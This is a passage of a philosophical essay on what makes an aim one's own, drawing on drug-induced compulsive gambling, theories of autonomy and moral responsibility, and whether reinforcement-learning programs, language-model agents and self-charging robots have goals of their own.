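In the model, a random fluctuation determines when the wrist moves. The person is ready to flick it because she agreed to take part, and that agreement keeps the steady input high enough for noise to reach the threshold. So an aim can explain why a movement happens, while noise explains its exact timing. "Self-initiated" therefore can't mean that the aim appears from nowhere at the moment of action. In Libet's experiment, the experimenter's request had started the process several minutes earlier.

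Flicking a wrist for no reason is also unlike most of what people do for something they care about. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between two charities. The usual readiness potential was absent or much weaker when the choice affected the donation than when both charities would get the same amount regardless. Noise may still play a part in such decisions even if no signal appears on the scalp. But if the result holds up, we can learn little from the readiness potential about why the player enters a tournament or gives up a holiday to train, and more about how she picks a moment to start when any moment would do.

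## Whose aim it is, and why that matters for responsibility and moral status

The patient's blood pressure tablet widens her arteries regardless of what she wants, but some drugs change what people want. Dopamine agonists, such as ropinirole and pramipexole, activate the brain's dopamine receptors in place of dopamine. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, in which cells that make dopamine die, and for restless legs syndrome. Some people who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Neurologists call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

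One such person is Emma, whose story appears in Correio Braziliense's *'Arruinou minha vida'* (2026), a version of a BBC report. She took ropinirole for restless legs, gambled compulsively, and felt as if something was controlling her. She says she lost at least £30,000. She connected the gambling to her medicine only after her husband looked it up.

A compulsive gambler's movements are motivated. She opens a betting site in order to bet, and if the site closes her account, she will probably look for another. Her wish to bet organises what she does, so betting is her aim in the minimal sense that a motivated movement requires. But if a pill caused the wish, it is odd to call betting her own aim in any stronger sense.

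### How far the drug is the source of the desire

In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported interviews with 3,090 people with Parkinson's disease in the United States and Canada. Of those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. Among all the patients, 5.7% shopped compulsively and 5.0% had a gambling problem. A manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*.

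These figures count people who had a disorder when the researchers interviewed them, so they miss anyone who developed one later. Corvol (2019), in *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, describes 411 patients whom specialists interviewed yearly for up to five years. Among those who had no disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of agonist users developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of people who never took an agonist. Only 55 of the 411 had never taken one, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%. Disorders were more common with larger doses and longer treatment, and they gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking the drug.

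Questionnaire surveys also give high figures, partly because they count symptoms that a doctor might not diagnose as a disorder. About 45% of people with Parkinson's disease reported at least one of these behaviours in *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, and 42 of 90 patients did so in *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, a study from southern Brazil.

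The disease alone doesn't seem to produce the desires. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (2013) compared 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people. Gambling symptoms occurred in 1.2% of the patients and 0.7% of the healthy group, and buying symptoms in 3.0% and 2.1%.

We can estimate how often the drug makes the difference. According to the American Academy of Neurology, Corvol's study found 119 new cases a year per 1,000 people who had taken an agonist and 26 per 1,000 who had not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the drug's share of the cases among users would be:

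(119 − 26) / 119 ≈ 78%

The same calculation with Weintraub's figures gives about 60%. Neither study assigned the drugs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if someone taking an agonist starts gambling compulsively, they probably would not have done so without the drug.

The drug seems to work on tastes and opportunities that are already there, rather than supplying the whole desire. The same drug leads one person to bet and another to buy clothes. In Weintraub's study, the disorders were more common in the United States than in Canada, and among people with a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems.

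It may do so partly by changing how people learn. Untreated patients learn poorly from rewards but normally from punishments, and dopamine agonists tend to reverse this. Suppose a bet wins £10 four times in ten and loses £10 the other six times, so it costs £2 on average. After each bet, the gambler's estimate of what the bet is worth moves part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (result − old estimate)

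If *a* is the same for wins and losses, her estimate will settle around −£2. But suppose the drug makes *a* 0.3 after a win and only 0.1 after a loss. Her estimate will then settle around the value *V* at which the two effects balance:

0.4 × 0.3 × (10 − *V*) = 0.6 × 0.1 × (10 + *V*)

This makes *V* about £3.33, so she has learned to value a bet that loses money. The numbers are invented, and real gamblers often know they are losing, but the example is a problem for Dretske's view that an animal's goals come from its own past successes. The gambler learned to bet from her own wins, so Dretske would have to count winning as her goal, even though the drug distorted what she learned.

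### Why "self-initiated" can't mean uncaused

It is tempting to say that the gambler's aim isn't her own because something else gave it to her. But every aim has a history in genes, upbringing or, for a machine, design and training. The following argument shows where the temptation leads:

1. An aim is a system's own only if the system gave itself that aim.
2. To give itself an aim for a reason, the system must already have had another aim.
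3. That earlier aim must also have been its own, so the system must have given itself that aim too, and so on without end.

The player would have had to start choosing her aims before she was born. The philosopher Galen Strawson used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. Supposing that the series began with an uncaused aim doesn't help, because a wish that appeared in the player by pure chance would be no more her own than one that came from a pill.

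The best response is to reject the first step, as Ellis does in *Action, Embodied Mind, and Life World*. He grants that earlier interactions have shaped the agent but denies that this prevents the action from being self-initiated. In his example, a teacher feels uneasy in class because a student is having problems elsewhere. The student's problems prompt the feeling, but the feeling also depends on the teacher's decision, much earlier in life, to devote himself to education.

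Ellis still needs to distinguish influences that shape a person's aims from influences that replace them. He says that neo-Nazi recruits are "the agents of their own deception", since propaganda works on people who are already looking for a life story that feels meaningful. A dopamine agonist may also work on an existing trait, such as a taste for risk, yet few people would call Emma the agent of her own gambling problem.

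### Aims that bypass a person's judgement

Perhaps propaganda differs from a pill in giving people claims they could examine and reject. Mele, who imagined the demon and the coasting driver, has defended a view of this kind. In one of his examples, a dean wants Beth, a talented but relaxed philosopher, to work as hard as her colleague Ann. Brainwashers secretly give Beth Ann's values overnight. Beth now works just as hard as Ann, and just as happily, but Mele thinks that only Ann's devotion to her work is autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess her new values.

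This gives the expected answer about the gambler, and about a woman who wakes up wanting to collect stamps because a scientist secretly altered her brain. Hunger is less straightforward, because a baby doesn't become hungry by reasoning. Mele can say that a baby has no power of judgement to bypass. But then a scientist who designed a newborn's values would be giving the child values of its own, which is hard to accept if values the same scientist implanted in an adult wouldn't be the adult's own.

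A chemical origin can't be enough to stop an aim from being a person's own. The apathetic patient whom Adam and colleagues described became sensitive to rewards again after treatment that boosted dopamine. It seems natural to say that the treatment let his own aims affect him. If we say this because he cared about such things before his illness, we are asking whether his present motivation fits the rest of him, rather than where it came from.

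Derk Pereboom used four cases to challenge any line based on history. In each, Professor Plum murders someone for selfish reasons, endorses his own desires, and could have responded to different reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists produce his thoughts moment by moment. In the second, they program him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict community trains him, and in the fourth, ordinary causes determine what he does. Pereboom says that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible.

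Michael McKenna replies that the argument can also be run in reverse. If we are confident that an ordinary murderer is responsible, and the differences between neighbouring cases don't matter, we should conclude that the manipulated Plum is responsible too. The cases don't settle which judgement to give up, but they make it harder to defend the view that manipulation excuses Plum and a harsh upbringing doesn't.

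### The unwilling addict

In a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt looked at how a person relates to her desires now, rather than at their history. He described an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants not to take it. The addict wants the second desire to be the one that moves him, so if he takes the drug because of the craving, he can meaningfully say that the force that moved him wasn't his own. Frankfurt contrasted him with a willing addict, who is just as addicted but is happy to be moved by the craving.

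Emma sounds like the unwilling addict when she says that something seemed to be controlling her. But some patients on these drugs may not even consider the disorders a problem, says Laura Boylan, a neurologist quoted by the American Academy of Neurology. Patients also tend to under-report the disorders, according to *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, but shame could explain that just as well as contentment. The difference matters a great deal on Frankfurt's view, because a gambler who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by her wish to bet has made that wish her own.

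This result looks wrong if the drug also made her content with the wish, but Frankfurt accepted it. He later wrote that if someone identifies with the desires that move her, it doesn't matter how she came to do so. He would therefore say that the implanted wish to collect stamps is the woman's own, as long as she is happy to act on it.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire. The addict wants to take the drug and wants not to want it, and it isn't obvious why the second desire should count as more his own than the first. We could ask whether he endorses the second desire too, but that starts a regress. Frankfurt thought that a decisive commitment ends the regress, because a person can commit herself without leaving any further question open. Commitment does seem to feel that way, but people can commit themselves decisively under the influence of a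 drug.

Hunger poses a different kind of problem for Frankfurt's account. A hunger striker doesn't want her hunger to move her, yet it isn't alien to her in the way that the gambler's craving may be. A mouse probably has no desires about its desires, but it would be strange to conclude that a hungry mouse is acting on somebody else's aim. There seem to be two ways to have an aim of one's own. An aim can belong to an organism because the organism's needs and activity sustain it, or to a person because she endorses it. The hunger striker's hunger is hers only in the first way. Frankfurt's account is about what a person endorses, so the mouse isn't a counterexample to it, but we also can't use it to determine whether simpler creatures have aims of their own.

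### How well an aim fits with the others

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed in 1999 that we judge whether a motive is someone's own by looking at the whole personality. They discuss Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Huck doesn't endorse the sympathy that moves him, and even thinks it a weakness. But it fits with much else in his character, so it seems more truly his than the rule he learned.

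The gambler's wish to bet fits badly with her other aims, such as paying her bills and staying married, and it doesn't give way when these are at risk. Emma's gambling put her family in debt. Hunger usually does give way for a while, as when people finish a meeting before having lunch.

Whether an aim is integrated depends on whether the person's other concerns can influence it, not on how cleverly she pursues it. A compulsive gambler may use all her knowledge and skill to borrow money and hide her losses, but her gambling is integrated only if something like her concern for her family can also make her bet less. Researchers could at least partly test this by checking whether patients bet less when betting threatens something they care about, just as experimenters test whether rats press a lever less for a pellet they have learned to dislike.

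Integration also has awkward cases. Someone who falls in love or changes religion may acquire an aim that conflicts with nearly everything she wanted before, yet we usually still think the aim is hers. We may have to wait to see whether the rest of her life adjusts to it. Also, if a manipulator is thorough, as Beth's was, the values he implants will fit perfectly and so count as her own. Anyone who finds this unacceptable will want to add a condition about how an aim was acquired.

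Another possibility is that an aim belongs to a system if it helps the system keep existing. This would explain why hunger is the mouse's own, and it is close to the condition that best excluded the self-repairing robot. But it has odd implications for people. If a scientist secretly gave a dangerously underweight woman a craving for bread, the craving would be her own because it kept her alive. The player's wish to win would not be the player's own, because it does not help the player survive.

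| What makes an aim one's own | Gambler on a dopamine agonist | Hunger | Implanted wish to collect stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right origin | No, if the drug bypassed her judgement | Yes, if inborn needs count | No |
| Endorsement | Only if she is content to be moved by it | Not for a hunger striker | Yes, if she is content |
| Fit with other aims | Mostly not | Usually | Yes, once it fits |
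| Help in continuing to exist | No | Yes | Only by accident |

No criterion in the table matches every ordinary judgement. For human beings, the closest is probably whether an aim fits with the person's other aims. This fit can be a matter of degree, which suits the gambler's case. For bacteria and other creatures with few aims, it seems more useful to ask whether the aim helps the system to exist.

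### Who is answerable

Dnews' *Δικηγόρος έκλεψε 600.000 λίρες για σεξ και αντίκες*, another retelling of a BBC report, describes a solicitor who took pramipexole for Parkinson's disease. He stole £600,000 from 13 clients, 11 of them over 80, and spent it on pornographic websites and antiques. According to the court case, the drug caused his impulsive behaviour.

Even if the craving wasn't his own, he may still have been answerable for the thefts, because wanting antiques is different from taking money from people with dementia to pay for them. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that responsibility depends on whether the mechanism that produces an act responds to reasons and is the agent's own. A similar test, traditional in law, is whether the accused would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. A thief who would have waited until the policeman left could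 respond to at least one reason. But resisting for an hour is easier than resisting for months, so passing this test doesn't show that he could have resisted the craving indefinitely.

Responsibility also depends on what people know. Someone who has read a warning, notices that she is gambling more and tells nobody is more responsible for her later losses than Emma, who didn't know what was happening. A drunk driver is in a similar position, since she could have avoided getting drunk before she drove. This reasoning applies less well to patients who don't notice their symptoms. According to Vidal's *Sécuriser l'usage des médicaments dopaminergiques*, the French medicines regulator warns that the disorders can develop gradually without the patient being aware of them, and asks doctors to question relatives as well.

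Some of the responsibility may therefore lie with other people. Emma says she told her doctor's surgery on an online form that she had a gambling problem and was taking ropinirole, but the doctor didn't connect the two. hirado.hu's *„Tönkretette az életem* (2026) repeats the BBC's finding that the manufacturer, GSK, learned in 2000, seven years before the first warnings about increased sex drive, that a man had sexually abused a child while taking the drug. He went to prison, but a Belgian court acquitted another man in a case that also involved paedophilia. Different laws and evidence could explain the two outcomes, so we can't infer a general rule from them.

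If the disorders fade when patients stop taking the drug, as Corvol's results suggest, there is also less need for punishment, because a new prescription may protect the public better than a prison sentence. The solicitor's clients were owed their money regardless of how much he was to blame.

### Whether getting what one wants is good for one

Ownership of an aim also affects whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself. If a thermostat fails, the house gets cold and the householder suffers. Nothing bad seems to have happened to the thermostat, because the aim of keeping the house warm was never its own.

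According to one theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Derek Parfit tested this theory in 1984 by imagining an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes anyone who takes it wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The supply never runs out, and each dose satisfies the desire at once. If every satisfied desire made a life better, we would do people a favour by addicting them to this drug, but Parfit thought almost nobody would agree to it.

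Defenders of the theory can restrict it to desires about how one's life as a whole should go. Most people don't want a life of daily injections, so satisfying the induced desire wouldn't help them. On this version, Emma's life went worse each time she placed a bet, even though she got what she wanted at that moment. But this version relies on something very like endorsement, which a bacterium isn't capable of. Anyone who thinks that things can go well for a bacterium has to explain this in another way, most likely by appealing to its continued existence.

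### Feeling, aims and moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake and not only because of its effects on others. Many philosophers think this requires felt experience. Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being which can't suffer or enjoy anything has no interests to take into account. Kicking a stone along the road doesn't harm the stone, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it would suffer.

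Other philosophers think that desires or aims can be enough for moral status. They point out that people care about more than how their lives feel. In Robert Nozick's example, most people wouldn't want to plug into a machine that gave them perfectly convincing experiences of success, because they want to actually succeed. Someone whose friends secretly despise her may be worse off, even if she never finds out. These examples are good evidence that more than feelings matters to people, but everyone in them is conscious. A defender of the feeling-based view can therefore reply that aims matter only for beings that also feel.

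David Chalmers imagined Vulcans, beings who are conscious and have goals but feel no pleasure, pain or other emotion. He thought it would plainly be wrong to kill one to get to work an hour earlier. If he is right, pleasure and pain aren't necessary for moral status. The example doesn't settle whether a being with goals but no experience would have moral status. Chalmers thought it wouldn't, while Shelly Kagan has argued that preferences could be enough without feeling.

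Paul Taylor went much further in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He held that every organism, including a plant, is a centre of activity directed towards its own good, and deserves respect for that reason. Drought can be bad for a tree, but that doesn't obviously give anyone a reason to help it. Rust is bad for a car, and most people would treat an infection without regret for the bacteria. Taylor could answer that the car has no good apart from its owner's, which is again a claim about whose good it is. He could add that a person may defend herself against organisms that threaten her. That would permit antibiotics, but his view still implies that killing bacteria for no reason would wrong them.

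### Ellis on motivation that nobody feels

Ellis holds that aims and feelings don't always go together. If they did, the two sides would agree about every actual case. He says that motivation and emotion are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient for it. Embryos are one of his examples of purpose without awareness, and he even uses "care" in a non-conscious sense when he denies that a thermostat cares about its objective.

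He adds that an organism is conscious only if its interest in the future produces an image of what it is looking for, and this activity resonates with signals from the senses or with memories. He cites work on cats whose brains took on the pattern for the smell of fish before any fish arrived. Such a pattern could presumably occur without awareness too, so his account depends heavily on what "resonate" means.

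If motivation is necessary for consciousness, nothing can feel without having aims. Chalmers's Vulcans would also be impossible, since Ellis says in his 2023 book that people can consciously feel their motivations only through emotion. The two sides could then disagree only about beings that have aims but no feelings.

The evidence that motivation is necessary for consciousness isn't conclusive. In the interview, Ellis and Maruszewski discuss Antonio Damasio's finding that people can remain conscious after damage to parts of the cortex, but not after the destruction of deeper regions where emotion and motivation begin. Those regions also keep the brain awake, so destroying them could end consciousness for that reason alone. People with auto-activation deficit are conscious but almost inactive. They still act on request, so they haven't lost all motivation and aren't a counterexample.

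The blood pressure reflex suggests one limit on the aim-based view of moral status. Nobody thinks a doctor should weigh the reflex's purpose against the patient's wish to be healthy. Defenders of the view can explain this by saying that only whole organisms have moral status, and that the reflex matters only through its contribution to the patient. But a bacterium is a whole organism, so they must either grant it moral status or give a further reason not to.

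### The argument that valuing creatures have value

Ellis offers an argument that might settle who counts. As he puts it in the interview, it runs roughly like this:

1. If we value someone for being a good musician or for making us happy, we value that person only as a means to something else.
2. When we value people for their own sake, we do so because they are valuing creatures.
3. All valuing creatures have this property.
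4. Consistency therefore requires us to recognise intrinsic value in all of them.

The argument works well for the gambler. On this view, value lies in the creature that values things rather than in what she values, so she matters just as much while a drug is distorting her desires.

Its second step is open to doubt. A mother who loves her son for his own sake doesn't seem to love him because he is a creature that values things, since every other child is one too. She may love him without any such reason. Ellis could reply that moral concern works differently from love, but he bases this concern partly on the emotional systems behind nurturing and separation distress, which attach animals to particular others.

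Even if the step is true, it describes what we value, and people can value things that have no intrinsic worth. Ellis adds that without intrinsic value we would lose the basis for a sense that life has meaning. That is a reason to hope he is right, but it isn't evidence that he is. His book opens with a warning about people who let what they want to believe determine what they do believe.

The main difficulty is the word "valuing". In the 2023 book, Ellis says that action requires motivation and that motivation presupposes valuing something. Since he also thinks motivation can occur without consciousness, it seems to follow that some things value without feeling. The argument would then extend intrinsic value to embryos and bacteria, and possibly to ecosystems, whose balance he counts as purpose-directed. He might prefer to restrict intrinsic value to creatures that are conscious of what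 they value, and the book does mention "a conscious and valuing creature". But then he would have to explain why consciousness makes the difference, which the appeal to consistency can't do.

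## Whether artificial systems have aims of their own

Ellis's argument would give intrinsic value to every valuing creature, but he doesn't count computers among them. In the interview with Maruszewski, he says that people use their surroundings to carry out actions that have value and meaning, and that non-living computers can't give value or meaning to any action. Yet some programs, before acting, calculate a number that programmers call a "value", and Ellis would have to say that this number isn't value in his sense.

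### A program that learns to open a door

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Suppose it plays a game with two rooms. In the first room, it can take a coin worth 2 points, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door is a treasure worth 10 points, and taking it also ends the game.

The program's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value of an action is the total reward that the program can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for a little less. A common method called Q-learning stores an estimate of each action's value and corrects it after every move:

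new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward + *g* × best estimate in the next room − old estimate)

Here *a* is the speed of learning, say 0.5, and *g* is the discount on later rewards, say 0.9. All the estimates start at 0, and the program sometimes tries actions at random.

| Trips through the door | Estimate for opening the door | Estimate for taking the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
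| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many | 9 | 10 |

The estimate for the coin never rises above 2, so after two trips the program ranks the door higher, although opening it has never earned a point.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that this kind of learning gives a program a goal. He starts from Dretske's view that goals come from learning, but thinks it attributes goals to too many systems. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. An internal pattern came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training preserved the link from that pattern to the answer "panda". AlexNet seems to meet Dretske's conditions for action, but it doesn't seem to have a goal.

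According to Butlin, AlexNet has no way to learn that one output can be useful for the sake of a later one. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its trainers supply the right answer each time. The game program, by contrast, receives only points, and its moves determine which room comes next. Dretske would not have welcomed this use of his theory. Butlin mentions that Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be genuinely intelligent, because being artificial was incompatible with being a product of learning.

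The experiment on rats and disliked pellets suggests a harder test. Suppose the program's estimate for the door has settled at 9. We then make the treasure worthless and set the program's estimate for it to 0. The program still opens the door, because it stored the 9 separately. Each trip now halves that number, so the program opens the door three more times before it takes the coin instead. A program with a map of the rooms could look ahead, find nothing of value behind the door, and take the coin at once.

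By the standard of the rat experiments, then, the Q-learning program acts from habit. Butlin says his account of goals isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes a stronger claim only for systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead. He thinks we may reasonably say they act for reasons.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. Machines can also meet this definition, but it seems to include a program that plans with a map and exclude one that only stores estimates. Butlin's definition counts the program that learns as an agent, and excludes one that plans with a map its programmers supplied, because it hasn't learned anything. So people who agree that machines can be agents may still disagree about which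 machines are.

### A language model with a task

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text. Butlin argued in 2022 that a model with only this training is not an agent, because its predictions don't affect which text it sees next, so it can't learn to produce one word for the sake of what will follow. Companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps, where each action does affect what comes next. By Butlin's criterion, many of these models probably have goals.

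Suppose a user asks such a model to book the cheapest train to Vienna on Friday. The model can search the web, compare prices and fill in forms, and if one site is down it tries another. If the user changes the destination to Prague, it looks for different trains, and if she cancels the request, it stops. On three of the four questions for telling a motivated change from a pushed one, the model does about as well as the football player pursuing victory, which leaves the question of whether the aim is its own.

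A model that buys a train ticket because a user asked it to may still have an aim of its own, though the aim most obviously belongs to the user. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses the phrase "agent-for" for a system that serves a purpose meaningful to somebody else. But a patient who squeezes a handle because a doctor asks her to is trying to do as he asked, and perhaps the model similarly aims to do what users ask, with the ticket as a means to that. If so, we should look for its aims in its training rather than in the request.

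*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter condition. It argues that any autonomous system pursues the goals it starts with, but an agent can also develop new ones along the way. A hunter, for example, may learn something on one trip that makes him look for fish on the next. The booking model forms subsidiary goals, such as finding a site that works, but it drops them once it has the ticket. If it keeps no memory between tasks, those goals can't affect what it does in later tasks.

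It is also unclear what the system is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) discusses the conditions for agency proposed by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and points out that we have to choose a boundary before asking whether a system is the source of its own actions. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, the system only produces text. If we include the software that lets it use websites, the system books trains. If we include the user, the system contains someone who wants to go to Vienna. We don't have to choose a boundary for a bacterium, because it makes its own membrane, but a language model makes no such boundary.

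### A robot that has to stay charged

Designers can make a machine's rewards depend on its own condition. Consider a robot that works best with its battery at 80% and its motor at 40 degrees. We can measure how far it is from this state, and reward it for getting closer:

need = (80 − charge)² + (40 − temperature)²

reward = need before − need after

Suppose that ten minutes at the charger adds 10 percentage points of charge and warms the motor by 5 degrees.

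| State before charging | Need before | Need after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40 degrees | 900 | 425 | 475 |
| 78%, 40 degrees | 4 | 89 | −85 |
| 70%, 60 degrees | 500 | 625 | −125 |

The coin in the game is always worth 2 points, but charging is rewarding only when the robot is low on power and not too hot. In this way charging is like food, which appeals to a hungry animal and may disgust a full one. Unlike a thermostat, a robot that learns by reinforcement can also learn to stay near a charger before its battery runs low.

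This makes the robot more like an organism, but the formula would work just as well in a simulation where "charge" was only a number in memory. A real robot does stop if it lets its battery run down, though anyone can start it again. An engineer could make the damage lasting by building the robot from soft materials that dry out and crack unless it maintains them. The robot would then satisfy something like Di Paolo's condition of adaptivity, since it would respond to getting closer to its limits. But Di Paolo proposed adaptivity as an addition to self-production, not a replacement for it. A robot that maintains itself but whose body and controller were made by others still produces hardly any of what keeps it going.

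| View | Game program | Language model with a task | Robot that has to stay charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Purposeful, if what it sees guides its moves | Purposeful, because search results guide its next steps | Purposeful, because it corrects errors in charge and temperature |
| Predictive (Dennett) | Barely a goal in two rooms, but clearly one in a complex game | A goal, because nobody could predict its steps from its circuits | A goal as far as this predicts better than the wiring |
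| Representational (Davidson) | No beliefs or desires, because it has no language | Possibly, if it means what it writes | No beliefs or desires, because it has no language |
| Representational, based on learning (Butlin) | A goal | Probably a goal, if it learned from the results of its actions | A goal, if it learned which actions help later |
| Self-organisation (Ellis and Newton) | No aim, because it doesn't maintain itself | No aim, for the same reason | No aim, unless it replaces its parts and regulates itself |

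### Jaeger and Seth on living organisation

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) makes a fuller case against machine aims than Ellis does. He grants that algorithms can have purposes and even some autonomy, since they can choose among tasks without a person stepping in, but he denies that the purposes are their own. "An algorithm's goals are ultimately always imposed from outside", he writes, because people provide its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. No one gives an organism its basic goal of staying alive.

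Jaeger traces this difference to autopoiesis, or self-production. For example, the enzymes that read a cell's genes are products of reading genes. A computer program doesn't build the processor that runs it, and engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can so that one machine can run any program. Jaeger thinks that putting the program in a robot's body leaves this separation in place, and that more data or connections don't help either, because "agency is not a matter of size or scale".

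He adds that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and an animal first has to work out what its problems are. An algorithm's world is small, consisting only of its instructions and data in a format that somebody chose. He thinks simulating a cell wouldn't overcome these differences. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

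The case against artificial systems having aims of their own is weakest when it appeals to where their goals come from. Natural selection and upbringing also shape an organism's goals from outside. Engineers, moreover, don't simply write a goal into a modern system. *Discovering Agents* (2022) describes systems that are built from parts that aren't agents, are trained in several phases with different goals, and become goal-directed overall. The engineers choose the rewards, but they may not know what the system has learned to pursue. This doesn't make the learned goal the system's own, but it does make "imposed from outside" a poor description of it.

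Jaeger's argument from self-production is better, because it concerns what organisms do now rather than who started them off. But it depends on treating an algorithm as something that exists only in symbols. Butlin says his claims about agency apply to running systems, not algorithms. A running system is a physical thing that uses electricity and may move an arm or spend somebody's money. Jaeger can answer that it still doesn't make or maintain itself, which is true of nearly every machine today. The dispute is then over whether having an aim requires self-production.

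We can approach the question by asking what sort of thing an aim is. A simulated storm doesn't wet anything, but a program that plays chess really does play chess. If aims are like wetness, they depend on what a system physically does to keep itself going, and Jaeger is right. If they are like playing chess, a system only needs the right organisation to have them. The example of the bacterium partly supports Jaeger, since its most basic aim seems inseparable from its metabolism. The player's wish to win is more like playing chess, because it consists largely in how she chooses between ways of playing.

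The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related argument about consciousness in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. He holds that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone isn't enough for it. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but would grow more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it isn't always clear which property computers lack, or why it matters.

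These replies have less force against Jaeger, who says exactly which property he means. But Seth's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to aims, because someone could agree with him that computers feel nothing and still think, as Ellis does about embryos, that a system can have aims without feeling anything.

### What it would take for a machine to value something

Ellis could argue, with good reason, that the estimate of 9 for opening the door isn't a value in any serious sense. If every number in the game program were multiplied by −1 and the program chose the lowest estimate instead of the highest, it would make exactly the same moves, although every "reward" would now be negative. So a number isn't good for the program just because it is large or positive.

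However, the argument proves less than it seems to. A brain could also signal something good by making certain cells fire less, and nobody would conclude that its owner disliked the thing. The signal's effect is what matters. Butlin asks, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, what features a state needs in order to represent something as good or bad. In the game, an outcome with a high reward makes the program more likely to repeat whatever led to it, and this stays the same when the signs change. Those who think valuing consists in a role of this kind can say that the program values the treasure a little, while those who think valuing requires feeling will say that it doesn't value anything.

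Ellis can't fully accept the second answer, because he thinks motivation can exist without anyone feeling it. Newton comes closer to it. According to the interview, she said that human understanding differs from machine knowledge because people are motivated to act on their surroundings and feel those motivations. This is a reason to doubt that a language model understands "Vienna" as a traveller does. It is a weaker reason to deny that the model has the aim of booking a ticket, unless a system must feel all its aims.

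Ellis's remaining ground for excluding computers is self-organisation. He refers to "non-living computers", so his claim may hold for every computer on sale today without excluding a machine that makes and repairs itself. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) identifies plausible routes to robust agency in AI systems in the near future, and treats reinforcement learning as a useful place to start partly because it is central to agency in people and animals. Supporters of the biological case can accept this similarity in learning, but they would say that an animal learns to serve needs it already has, whereas the game program does not need the treasure.

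### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) try to replace such disputes with a measurement. They build on Dennett's intentional stance and measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

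1. Suppose that the mouse wants the cheese but may not be very good at getting it. Work out what this predicts for every possible rate of success, from never reaching the cheese to always reaching it.
2. Pick the rate that fits best. Here it predicts that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse actually did, and average it. The result is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50.
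4. Do the same for random guessing, which gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69.
5. Subtract the second result from the first. The mouse's goal-directedness is about 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. They also prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, so a fan watching the match on television scores 0 for her team's victory, however much she wants it.

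The score depends on how demanding the goal is. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a small grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four along each of two sides. An optimal program scored lower for the larger targets, because reaching them was weaker evidence that it was trying to.

The choice of what to measure matters even more. If a system's "goal" can be to do whatever it does, then any system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. We have to look at effects beyond the text, such as whether somebody gets a train ticket. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low.

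MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness also cannot always distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. They prove that if a mouse can affect its dinner only through where it stands at noon, it must score at least as high for goal-directedness towards that position as towards dinner.

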